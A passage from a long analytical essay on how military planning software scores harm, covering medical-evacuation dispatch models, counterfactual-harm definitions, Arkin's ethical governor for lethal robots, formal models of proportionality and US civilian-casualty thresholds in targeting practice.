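Larger problems again need approximate methods. Rettke, Robbins and Lunday (2016), in *Approximate dynamic programming for the dispatch of military medical evacuation assets*, applied one to a scenario set in northern Syria. Their policy beat the nearest-helicopter rule by up to nearly 31% on a lifesaving measure. Wooten (2021), in *Examining How Standby Assets Impact Optimal Dispatching Decisions within a Military Medical Evacuation System*, compared such approximations with the true optimum on a smaller problem, an invented scenario in Iraq.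 The best approximate policy came within 2.62% of the optimum for patient survival and beat the nearest-helicopter rule in every case. All of these gains come from models, and they probably shrink when calls are rare, because sending one helicopter then rarely leaves another call waiting.

### Holding the only helicopter

Keneally's planner can choose between helicopters but can't hold the last one in reserve. *Examining military medical evacuation dispatching policies utilizing a Markov decision process model* (Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday, 2018) removed that restriction with a model in which dispatchers may accept, reject or queue a request.

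Suppose a base has one helicopter and a priority patient needs it now. The mission takes an hour, and with probability q an urgent call will come in during that hour. Whoever does not get the helicopter goes by road and misses the time limit. With Keneally's points, the two choices are worth

send now: 1

hold: 10q

Holding is better once q is above 10%. If q is 20%, holding is worth 2 points, twice as much as sending.

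At the call rate in Keneally's scenario, the planner should send the helicopter. Requests arrive once every 327 minutes on average, and about 16% of them involve an urgent patient, so q is roughly 3% even for the whole region. Calls would have to come about 3.6 times as often for holding the helicopter in reserve to be the better choice.

A routine patient fares much worse. The flight earns no points, so holding the helicopter is better whenever q is above zero. In Keneally's model, routine patients fly only because the rules force the planner to send an idle helicopter. Removing that rule to make the planner more flexible would strand 77% of casualties, even if the objective stayed the same.

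### Time limits, survival and equal service

Patients who arrive after the time limit earn no points. Under a 60-minute limit, a planner with one helicopter therefore scores more by collecting a priority patient who can arrive in 59 minutes than an urgent patient who would arrive in 61. The limit also affects the choice of helicopter. For an urgent call in Zabul, the local helicopter earns an average of 7.92 points under the American 60-minute limit, and the one from Kandahar earns 6.09. Under NATO's 90-minute limit, the averages are 10.12 and 9.69, so the planner gains much less by sending the nearer one. (The averages can exceed 10 because one call may involve several patients.) Keneally found three combinations of busy helicopters in which the best policy changed with the limit.

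Survival is closer to what people care about. Suppose the priority patient's chance of living is 99% by air and 97% by road, while an urgent patient's is 80% by air and 40% by road. Sending the helicopter now raises the priority patient's chance by 2 percentage points. Holding it raises the urgent patient's chance by 40 percentage points if the urgent call comes. If q is the probability of that call, holding adds 40q percentage points on average, so it is better when q is above 5%. At a q of 7%, a planner that maximises survival holds the helicopter and one that uses Keneally's points sends it.

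That answer depends on the medic having classified the patient correctly. Graves, Jenkins and Robbins (2021), in *Analyzing the Impact of Triage Classification Errors on Military Medical Evacuation Dispatching*, built a dispatch model to study such errors. In the example here, if one in 20 "priority" patients is really urgent, the average gain from sending rises from 2 points to 3.9. The decision then switches at a q of almost 10%, so at 7% the helicopter should go after all.

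Aiming for equal service can reverse the choice again. Suppose the priority patient lives in an outlying district where 60% of patients reach the hospital in time, and the urgent call would come from a town where 90% do. A planner that maximises the lower of the two rates sends the helicopter to the district when the chance of an urgent call is 7%. It would do the same at 50%, giving up 20 points of expected survival in town for 2 points in the district, until the district's rate matched the town's. Researchers have long studied this trade-off between total coverage and fairness to rural areas in civilian ambulance services. A per-situation limit, such as a minimum rate for each district, would protect the outlying patients while giving up less expected survival than maximising the worst rate.

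### Searching for people

Unlike a dispatcher, who knows where the patient is, the drone planner in *Shrinking POMCP* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) must first find the people. The paper divides a neighborhood into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each 20 meters across. The planner's belief is a map of the probability that somebody is in each cell, which it updates from the drone's camera. At each step, the planner can move the drone north, south, east or west.

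The reward has two parts:

R = (1 if the drone finds someone) + α × (the cell's share of the total probability, on the first visit only)

The second part rewards the drone for exploring likely places, and α sets its weight. Both parts favor areas where people probably are, so the drone may cover a crowded block before a lone farmhouse. The reward is also the same for a person with a broken ankle as for one who is bleeding to death. The drone's flight software enforces no-fly zones as hard rules, separately from the reward.

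Simulating possible futures before every step is slow, and a drone can't hover while its computer plans. To save time, Zhang and colleagues have the drone follow a whole sequence of steps from one round of simulation when it is in parts of the map where the probability of finding anyone is low. It plans again only when it reaches a more promising area. In their simulators, this shortened searches significantly compared with the alternatives.

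People can also improve the belief. In *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021), 36 participants helped a simulated drone by watching camera feeds, sketching landmarks on its map and reporting where the target was relative to those landmarks. On average, the drone caught its target about twice as often with their help as it did alone. The drone had to intercept a moving target, so the result may not carry over to people who are trapped or lying still. The planner treats human reports as evidence that may be wrong, which seems right for a search after a disaster, when many reports are wrong.

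### Matching a medic's values

Experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first. In 2022 DARPA launched a program called In the Moment for decisions like this, which have no agreed right answer. The program describes a human decision-maker by a set of attributes, estimates them from the person's choices in test scenarios, and scores how closely an algorithm's choices match the person's. DARPA wanted the score to predict whether people would trust the algorithm enough to let it make decisions for them.

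Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested language models on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the view that some patients deserve care more than others. They instructed a model to decide like someone high or low in an attribute, then measured how often it picked the matching answer. Instructions alone could steer the models, and voting over repeated answers improved the match.

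A high score verifies that the software agrees with the chosen person, but not that this person's values are the right ones to copy. For example, a medic who considers moral desert might think that a wounded enemy deserves to wait. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so software that matched this medic perfectly would break the law. Any system designed to match a person's values therefore needs a hard rule that overrides the match.

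### Deaths that would have happened anyway

All the objectives so far score what happens to the patient, regardless of whether the planner's choice made a difference. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%.

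If the allergy is equally common among patients who would and would not have recovered untreated, the results for 100 patients are:

| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50 | 40 |
| Live because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| **Total survivors** | **80** | **80** |

A planner that maximises survival is indifferent between the two. Doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, consistently prefer treatment 1.

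Their definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, written ā. After action a in context x leads to outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}, summing over y\*

U measures how well off the person is, and y\* is an outcome the default might have produced for the same person. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. This gain is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2.

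The harm-penalised objective subtracts this harm as a weighted penalty:

maximise E[U] − λ E[h]

If λ is above zero, the planner chooses treatment 1. Using trial data for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly lower than the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

The trade can also be much worse. If the allergy affected 15% of patients instead of 20%, treatment 2 would save 85 in 100 but cause 7.5 deaths. With λ at 1, it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, against 0.8 for treatment 1, so the planner picks treatment 1 and five more patients in every 100 die. Someone can prefer the harmless treatment when survival rates are equal without accepting those five extra deaths, and many doctors would presumably refuse to accept them in a mass-casualty emergency.

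### When the environment changes

Scoring treatment 2 slightly lower, say by 0.05, avoids counterfactuals but can fail when the patients change. At a second hospital, both treatments might still have 80% survival, but treatment 1 kills ten patients in 100 who would have recovered, while treatment 2 kills no such patients. The planner would still choose treatment 1. Retraining it on the second hospital's records would not help, because the survival rates are the same as before.

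Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. A factual objective scores only the action, the context and the outcome. For any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favor a strictly harmful action, even if the planner retrains in the new conditions. The proof requires at least two actions besides the default, and a person who cares enough about outcomes that the better of any two actions depends on their outcomes. The result also covers objectives learned from human feedback. The harm-penalised objective never favors a strictly harmful action in any environment, provided λ is above zero.

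The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely it is. The guarantee for the harm-penalised objective also assumes that the planner has the correct causal model of its new environment, the equations that link actions and hidden factors, such as allergies, to outcomes. In the second hospital, even a harm-penalising planner would calculate harm wrongly and choose treatment 1 if it kept its old causal model. The planner's safety under the better objective therefore depends on causal knowledge that outcome records alone can't supply.

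### Choosing the default action

Harm under this definition depends on the default, and Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. They argue that people usually imply one when they ask about harm. Suppose a patient dies without treatment. If a passerby failed to help, the natural default is no treatment, so the passerby did no harm. If a doctor ignored a guideline requiring treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1, and the same deaths carry an expected harm of 0.3, since treatment 1 would have saved 30 patients in 100.

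The same ambiguity affects the single helicopter. Using the survival figures above and a λ of 1, with harm counted for each person separately, the planner gives different answers for different defaults:

- If the default is to send the helicopter, holding it harms the priority patient. The planner holds only if q is above 10%.
- If the default is to keep it in reserve, sending it harms the possible urgent patient. The planner holds whenever q is above 2.5%.

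Between those two figures, the default alone decides who gets the helicopter. Without a harm penalty, the decision switched at 5% regardless of the default. A harm-penalised planner therefore favors existing practice, and whoever specifies the default has a large say in who lives, perhaps without noticing.

In war, the choice of comparison could hide harm altogether. Suppose the usual way of attacking a certain kind of target would kill ten civilians, and a planner proposes an attack that would kill six of those ten. The harm is six deaths compared with no attack, but zero compared with usual practice, and the planner would then record a benefit of four lives. The proportionality rule concerns the civilian harm that an attack would cause, so the comparison with no attack fits it much better.

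Even "no attack" is unclear if the enemy would have killed the same people. Richens and colleagues discuss two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals a dollar from a man just before a second thief would have stolen two. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed his victim, and Richens and colleagues follow philosophers who say that the shooter did not. To get both answers, they measure direct harm in the theft, which leaves out the effect on the second thief, and total harm in the shooting. Somebody has to decide which measure applies. For an attack on a town, total harm would let a planner leave out of its count of harm any civilians it expects the enemy to kill later, based on a forecast that nobody could check afterwards.

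### A rival definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another available action could have led to something better. This definition doesn't require specifying what the planner would normally do, but it does require comparing each action with every alternative.

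This comparison changes the answer for the two treatments, making them equally harmful if survival is the default level and every avoidable death counts the same. Of every 100 patients given either treatment, 20 die, and 16 of those 20 would have lived with the other treatment. Richens and colleagues object that, in medicine, a drug is not normally called harmful because another drug would have worked better. They concede that the stricter comparison may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which treatment a patient needs.

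Richens and colleagues also describe a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. On their reading of the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because its test for causes lets them imagine a rescue in which the first sniper still doesn't fire. Under their own definition, the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died either way.

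Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also object that if the default is whatever doctors ought to do, a standard treatment that unexpectedly injures a patient counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and carries no moral approval, so one can always compare the standard treatment with no treatment. This answers the logical objection, but in practice a planner has one default in its code. If an organization chose its own standard procedure as that default, the planner would count the procedure as harmless even when it unexpectedly injured someone.

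### Inferring beliefs about harm from behavior

An auditor might try to infer from a system's choices how much harm it expects to cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far this can succeed. They assume that the system maximises expected utility, that the auditor can observe that utility, and that the system correctly predicts the results of each action in its training environment. The auditor can't see the system's beliefs, which are the probabilities in its causal model.

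Many causal models fit the same behavior, so the auditor can only find a range. Let S₀ be the survival rate under the default action and S the rate under the action in question. The share of people whom the system expects to die because of the action lies between

max{0, S₀ − S} and min{S₀, 1 − S}

The formula that Bellot and colleagues print differs from this and seems to be a slip. It gives a range of 30% to 50% for a treatment under which only 20% of patients die, because it bounds the share of people who would live either way. The corrected formula gives 0% to 20% for both treatments. A system could therefore learn both survival rates perfectly and still be wrong about which treatment kills people, and its choices would not reveal the mistake.

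Bellot and colleagues write in their introduction that beliefs about harm provably can't be inferred from behavior alone. Their theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because the range of possible values for expected harm is sometimes narrow. Suppose 99% of the people near a target would survive without an attack, and 70% would survive with one. The expected harm is then between 29% and 30%. The uncertainty is large in medicine because many patients would die anyway, but most civilians near a target would live if there were no attack. For attacks, the choice of default probably matters more than the hidden causal model.

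These ranges hold only for the environment in which the auditor watched the system. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if a system learns that some part of its environment has changed, but not how, an auditor can't use the system's past behavior to rule out any action it might take next.

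## Arkin's ethical governor and the attempt to write the laws of war as constraints

Between 2007 and 2012, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a different way to limit harm, with US Army funding. His "ethical governor" leaves the planner's objective unchanged and checks each lethal action the planner proposes. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe bounds. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

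### How the governor checks an action

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) describe the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the planner and the hardware that carries out its commands. The governor can allow an action, replace it with a permitted one or block it. When it intervenes, it signals the planner to replan and alerts the human operator.

The governor first turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It then compares these with a stored set of rules. The rule on cultural property, for example, forbids an attack when the following is true:

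target identified AND target near a cultural landmark

Some rules are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Others are obligations to attack, which come only from the rules of engagement. An attack goes ahead only if it passes five checks in order:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
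2. The system's certainty about the target's identity is above a threshold set for the mission.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. The governor can find a way to attack whose expected harm is acceptable for a target of that importance.

No obligation can override the prohibitions. The fourth check adds further caution by blocking even a lawful attack unless the orders require it.

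Turning everything into true or false discards information. With a 95% threshold, the governor treats a target identified with 95.1% certainty the same as one identified with 99.9% certainty, and the later checks don't use the difference. Yet 1,000 attacks at 95.1% certainty would include about 49 mistaken identifications, compared with about one at 99.9%.

### Harm and military necessity

For the fifth check, the prototype graded each target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and the expected harm as none, low, medium or high. Level 1 allowed no harm, level 2 low harm, levels 3 and 4 medium harm, and level 5 high harm. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. The casualty threshold rises with the importance of the target, which is closer to proportionality than a single fixed number. But "high" has no ceiling, so at level 5 the harm table blocks nothing. The necessity level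 is an input to the governor, so whoever sets it also sets the casualty threshold.

Arkin and colleagues say that this step follows the principle of double intention, the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that attackers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths as well as not intend them. But a program could follow their published algorithm exactly and still violate the duty to minimise harm. The algorithm starts with the most effective means of attack, looks for the least harmful way to use it, and stops if the harm is within the permitted level. Suppose the most effective means has a 90% chance of success and would kill two civilians on average, while the next has an 85% chance and would kill none. If the table allows two deaths, the governor never evaluates the second.

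### Simulated tests and the problem of perception

Arkin's team tested the prototype in a robot simulator. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and its controller proposes an attack. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and reports the reason. In another, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a way to attack that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and permits it because the target is important enough to allow limited harm.

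The funeral test depended on how the place was labeled. If the same mourners had gathered in an ordinary field, the rule would not have applied, and their safety would have depended on the harm estimate.

Both scenarios also began with a correct identification of the enemy. Arkin and colleagues assume that sensors can identify targets accurately and report how certain they are, which they acknowledge was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The tests therefore help verify the governor's logic, but they give no evidence of how often it would be wrong in the field. Formal proofs about such components have the same limit. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) checks a related design that predicts the consequences of each action, but those predictions could still be wrong. One property the paper checks is that the robot chooses to fall into a hole only if every alternative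 ends with a person in the hole, the robot in the hole or a person in a collision.

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats correct classification as the crucial question for Arkin's design. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had raised this question in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013). They argue that sensors can show that something is a human being but not much else, and that programmers have no definition of a civilian they could turn into a recognition algorithm, because Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

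Arkin answers that a machine can hold its fire and gather more evidence when its certainty is low. This works only if its certainty figures are correct. A machine whose figures are too high, as the tiger planner's were in the rain, will attack too readily. Better sensors and more testing can reduce this error, and image recognition has improved greatly since 2013. But these improvements would not settle whether a farmer who carries messages for fighters has lost legal protection, because that depends on how people interpret the law.

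### Responding to unexpected deaths

Arkin's team added a second component for cases in which the harm estimate proves wrong. After each attack, it compares the civilian harm it can detect with the harm that the governor predicted. If the excess is above a set tolerance, it adds to a running total that the team calls guilt:

guilt added = a × (weighted harm − θ)

Here θ is a threshold set at the start of the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1. The total can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it. As the total rises, the system loses the use of its most destructive weapons first and eventually all its weapons, until people have reviewed what happened.

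Sharkey and Suchman compare Arkin's "guilt" mechanism to a thermostat and suggest "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. They are right that "guilt" could mislead lawmakers about what the software does. The mechanism is still useful because it checks predictions against results, which a planner with a fixed model never does.

However, if an attack is expected to kill ten civilians and kills ten, it adds nothing to the total unless an operator complains. The factor a is also lower for important missions, so the same unexpected deaths count for less. In the simulated test, two civilian deaths were discovered because ground forces reported them. Without such reports, a drone might never detect people buried under a building.

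### Machines and frightened soldiers

The case for building such a system rests on how badly people behave in war. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) argues that a frightened soldier may shoot first to stay alive, while a machine doesn't need to protect itself. A machine also feels no anger, and it need not share the human tendency under stress to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. Arkin cites this tendency as a likely factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

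Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

The survey is good evidence that people under stress break the rules, but it can't show that machines would do better. The mistreatment it measured was hitting or kicking civilians and needlessly damaging property, which is mostly a different problem from choosing targets. Soldiers' fear is also a weak reason for autonomy, since a remote operator is out of danger too. Arkin replies that remote crews have been at fault for civilian deaths, and that distance can numb people to killing. He may be right, but then the survey doesn't help, because it covers neither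 remote crews nor the autonomous machines they should be compared with.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin calls his work on the governor "baby-steps" and does not claim to have a solution ready for the field. He considers a ban on lethal autonomous systems premature, but he supports a moratorium until they meet international standards and would limit their use to narrow situations. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, noted that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the governor. Arkin later adapted the design to monitor interactions between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers.

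### A formal model of the legal tests

In 2023 Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers published a more detailed model, based on NATO's procedure for selecting targets. Their proposed system lists the possible attacks, removes those aimed at unlawful targets, and predicts the possible results of the rest. It scores each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians, and averages the scores by probability. An attack must then pass five tests:

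| Test | An attack passes if | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | No attack with equal advantage does less harm | Ways to score advantage and harm |
| Proportionality | Harm is not excessive for the advantage | The ratio p at which harm becomes excessive |
| Minimising harm | No other attack has a higher ratio of advantage to harm | The same scores |
| Commander's goals | Every score reaches its minimum | The minimum scores |
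| Treaty obligations | It uses nothing that a treaty forbids | A list of what is forbidden |

Small choices in the formulas change what these tests do. The treaty rule on choosing between targets applies when they offer a "similar" advantage, but the formula requires the advantages to be equal. If one target scores 10 and another 10.01, the test removes neither, even if attacking one would do far more harm.

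The proportionality formula seems to contain a slip. It passes an attack when military advantage is at most p times the well-being of civilians, so a more useful attack is harder to justify than a less useful one that does the same harm. The description in words implies the condition

expected harm ≤ p × expected advantage

A program that followed the printed formula would pass verification against it and apply the wrong rule.

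Another problem arises because the tests run in parallel. Suppose attack A has an advantage of 2 and a harm of 0.1, attack B has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1, and the commander requires an advantage of at least 5. A fails the commander's test, and B fails the test for minimising harm because its ratio of advantage to harm is 10, while A's is 20. The system therefore recommends no attack, even if B is lawful. This mistake protects civilians, but commanders who encountered it often would probably stop using the software. Applying the commander's minimum first would fix it.

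The model also excludes outcomes whose probability is below a cutoff, which is another figure somebody has to choose. A 2% cutoff would exclude a 1% chance of killing 200 people, even though that chance adds two expected deaths.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers say the main difficulty is scoring the results, not applying the tests. People could write formulas for the scores or label examples for software to learn from. They also assume that some other component can already tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Their model makes the legal reasoning easy to inspect, but most of the judgment is in the numbers people put in.

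### When no plan can satisfy every rule

The governor can always avoid breaking a prohibition by not attacking. In other missions, every available plan breaks some rule, including the plan to do nothing. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give each rule a reward and look for the plan that satisfies the most valuable set:

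maximise Σ reward(φ), summing over the rules φ that the plan satisfies

They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Checking every subset of the n rules could take 2ⁿ searches, but their method combines the rules and needs only one search.

Their example is a mission to rescue three captured units with two drones and a ground vehicle. Each rescued unit earns 10 points, collecting them in the right order earns 10, and each vehicle that returns earns 1. Rescuing both the first and second units is impossible. The best plan sacrifices one drone and rescues the first and third units, for 20 + 10 + 2 = 32 points. Rescuing only the third unit would bring back all three vehicles but earn 10 + 10 + 3 = 23. If each returning vehicle were worth more than 10 points, the planner would save the drone and leave the first unit in captivity.

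The rewards therefore act like the weights in a weighted penalty. They can also create a strict priority order. With three rules worth 4, 2 and 1, the planner never breaks the first rule to satisfy the other two, because 4 is more than 2 + 1.

The method suits civilian harm poorly because each rule is either satisfied or broken. Once a plan breaks a rule against harming civilians, it loses no more reward for harming fifty people than for harming one. A designer could add rules for more than one casualty, more than ten and so on, which amounts to setting casualty thresholds. Tůmová and colleagues also assume that every action has a known result and leave changing environments to future work.

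### Whether proportionality can be computed

Sharkey and Suchman divide proportionality into an easy problem, how to attack a given target with the least harm, and a hard one, whether to attack at all given the civilians who would die. Arkin's governor and the 2023 model both offer methods for the easy problem, but for the hard one they rely on a table or a ratio that somebody has chosen.

Critics object that no such number can be right, because military advantage and civilian lives can't be measured in the same unit. Defenders usually reply that commanders already make this trade-off without a formula. Even *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that commanders have little objective basis for judging what is excessive.

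Their decisions do imply a rate of exchange. Suppose a commander approves an attack with an advantage of 10 and two expected deaths, but rejects one with the same advantage and four expected deaths. That commander's p lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Another commander's might lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and lawyers could accept both as reasonable. Software can therefore imitate a commander's judgments, but it can't derive a correct value of p from the law. This objection would hold even with perfect sensing, because an exact count of future deaths still wouldn't determine how many are too many.

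A commander can reconsider the trade-off in each new case, whereas a fixed p also applies to cases its author didn't foresee. But the lack of a formula doesn't make human judgment better than a machine's.

What counts as excessive depends on context. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge of military rules, includes a question about an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties. The reference answer restates the treaty rules and gives no number. Sharkey and Suchman point out that an attack may hinder the military effort by turning local people against the attacker. Better information could improve predictions of such effects, but it would not settle how much the resulting military advantage is worth.

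A post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that the machine need not make the judgment, because a commander can assess the attacks a weapon might carry out before authorising its use. This argument is convincing for a short mission in an area with no civilians, but it weakens as the mission gets longer, because civilians may arrive or the target may lose its importance after the commander has decided.

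### Who makes the legal determination

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make these legal judgments. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC says that software may inform a decision about proportionality but can't replace the person who makes it. That person and the commanders above them remain responsible. Users must be able to understand and challenge the software's output, and they need time to do so. A single system's output would probably not be enough to decide that a target is lawful.

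On this view, an officer who only approves or rejects the result of the five tests may not have made a real determination. The ICRC warns that combining many steps of analysis into one output can reduce the human role in this way.

Arkin agrees that a human must always be responsible for the use of such weapons, and his governor doesn't permit an attack until someone has accepted responsibility for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise states that accountability cannot pass to machines. The disagreement is about whether a commander who approves the rules and settings in advance has judged each later attack or only a type of attack. Perfect sensors would make the commander's forecast more reliable but wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

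Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that responsibility is not the crucial moral question and defend the use of such weapons within just war theory.

In the later *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still objects that the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians rests on respect for persons, which autonomous weapons fail to show. If he is right, it would be wrong to use even a governor with perfect sensors and perfect rules that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Arkin would presumably answer that the claims of the civilians it spared outweigh this objection.

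## Numerical limits on expected civilian deaths in US practice and in Gaza

Arkin's team made up the casualty limits in its prototype, but the US military used actual limits from the early 2000s until 2018. Planners estimated how many civilians a strike would harm. If the estimate exceeded a casualty threshold, someone more senior had to approve the strike. Israel used much higher thresholds in Gaza from October 2023. Both countries applied the threshold to each strike separately, and neither routinely checked its estimates against the deaths that followed.

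### How the US estimate works

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out how US forces estimate collateral damage. An analyst confirms that the target is lawful, draws a hazard area around it and looks for civilians and protected buildings inside. If there are none, the result is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next of five levels. Each level involves a finer analysis and usually more restrictions on how the attack may proceed. The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at Level 5, which is always required for targets with both military and civilian uses.

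The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the method, names three factors behind that number, which amount to

expected casualties = affected area × population density × casualty factor

The population density comes from tables with separate figures for day and night, and the casualty factor is a multiplier for how severely the strike would affect the people there. Suppose a strike would affect 500 square meters of housing with 4 people per 100 square meters at night, and the factor is 0.25. About 20 people would be present, so the estimate is 20 × 0.25 = 5 casualties. If half the residents go out during the day, the estimate falls to 2.5. With a threshold of 3, the night strike needs higher approval and the day strike does not, so the approval required depends on the table's figures for how many residents are home at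 each time. The briefing acknowledges that nobody can predict precisely who will be present.

A "low" result still allows some risk. At the first three levels, the hazard area ends where a standing person's chance of a serious or fatal wound drops below 10%. If each of 100 strikes left one person just outside that line with a 9% chance of such a wound, the expected number of people seriously wounded or killed would be nine, even though every strike had a "low" result.

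The count also depends on who is included. It includes civilians the enemy has forced to act as human shields and shields whose status is unclear, but not voluntary shields, because the Joint Chiefs treat them as taking part in the fighting. Wounded enemy fighters also count toward the threshold, which Adams (2017, Harvard National Security Journal) regards as a significant obstacle to operations.

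### What the estimate leaves out

The method doesn't account for weapon malfunctions, delivery errors or last-minute changes of tactics by the crew. It also excludes civilians whose arrival the analyst can't predict, such as people walking or driving past. The images behind an estimate may be 90 days old, or 180 if nothing seems to have changed. The Joint Chiefs say the method is "not an exact science" and warn commanders against treating its output as fact.

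Mistaken identity is a larger omission. The estimate covers civilians near a military target, so it takes for granted that the target is military. Yet the Joint Chiefs' own instruction notes that most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentified targets. Let C be the expected civilian deaths around the target, T the number of people in it, and m the probability that they are really civilians. If the strike kills everyone in the target, then

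expected civilian deaths = C + mT

For an isolated house with six people inside and a 10% chance of mistaken identity, the method gives zero expected civilian deaths and the formula gives 0.6. Under the method, the strike would pass even a threshold of zero, although 100 such strikes would kill 60 civilians on average.

### Who had to approve

Defense Daily traces the threshold to October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A drone had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, then arranged to set limits on expected civilian deaths in advance. According to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who led the drone operations cell that day, one purpose was to let commanders overrule such objections to strikes.

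In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30. According to *Off Target*, Human Rights Watch's study of the invasion, Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, reportedly had to approve any target above that limit personally. *Off Target* refers to 30 casualties, while a July 2003 New York Times report, archived by the sanctions campaign group CASI, refers to 30 deaths. A strike expected to kill 10 people and injure 40 would need Rumsfeld's approval only if the limit included injuries.

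By 2011 the US military called its limit on expected civilian deaths a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". For much of the Obama administration the limit was zero for most targets, until commanders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target. According to Gersten, it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

The threshold determined who made the decision but did not change the law. According to the Joint Chiefs' instruction, thresholds come from the rules of engagement and from guidance by the president or the defense secretary, and the method neither adds to nor reduces anyone's legal duties. Proportionality sets no fixed limit on civilian deaths. Under a threshold of 30, a strike expected to kill two civilians could be unlawful if the gain were trivial, and one expected to kill 35 could be lawful if the advantage were great enough.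 Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects the claim that using such a threshold is in itself a war crime. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that violated a threshold of zero. The strike broke policy but did not necessarily break the law.

Higher approval seems to have been easy to get. In 2003 commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold, and all received approval. Gersten says that in the later campaign against the Islamic State, General Lloyd Austin granted his requests "100 times out of 100". These approval rates may make the review look more lenient than it was, because planners may drop or change a strike before anyone has to ask. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that a review in 2003 began with more than 11,000 aim points. Planners discarded many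 and reduced the expected harm from others, leaving about two dozen high-casualty targets, 20 of which were hit.

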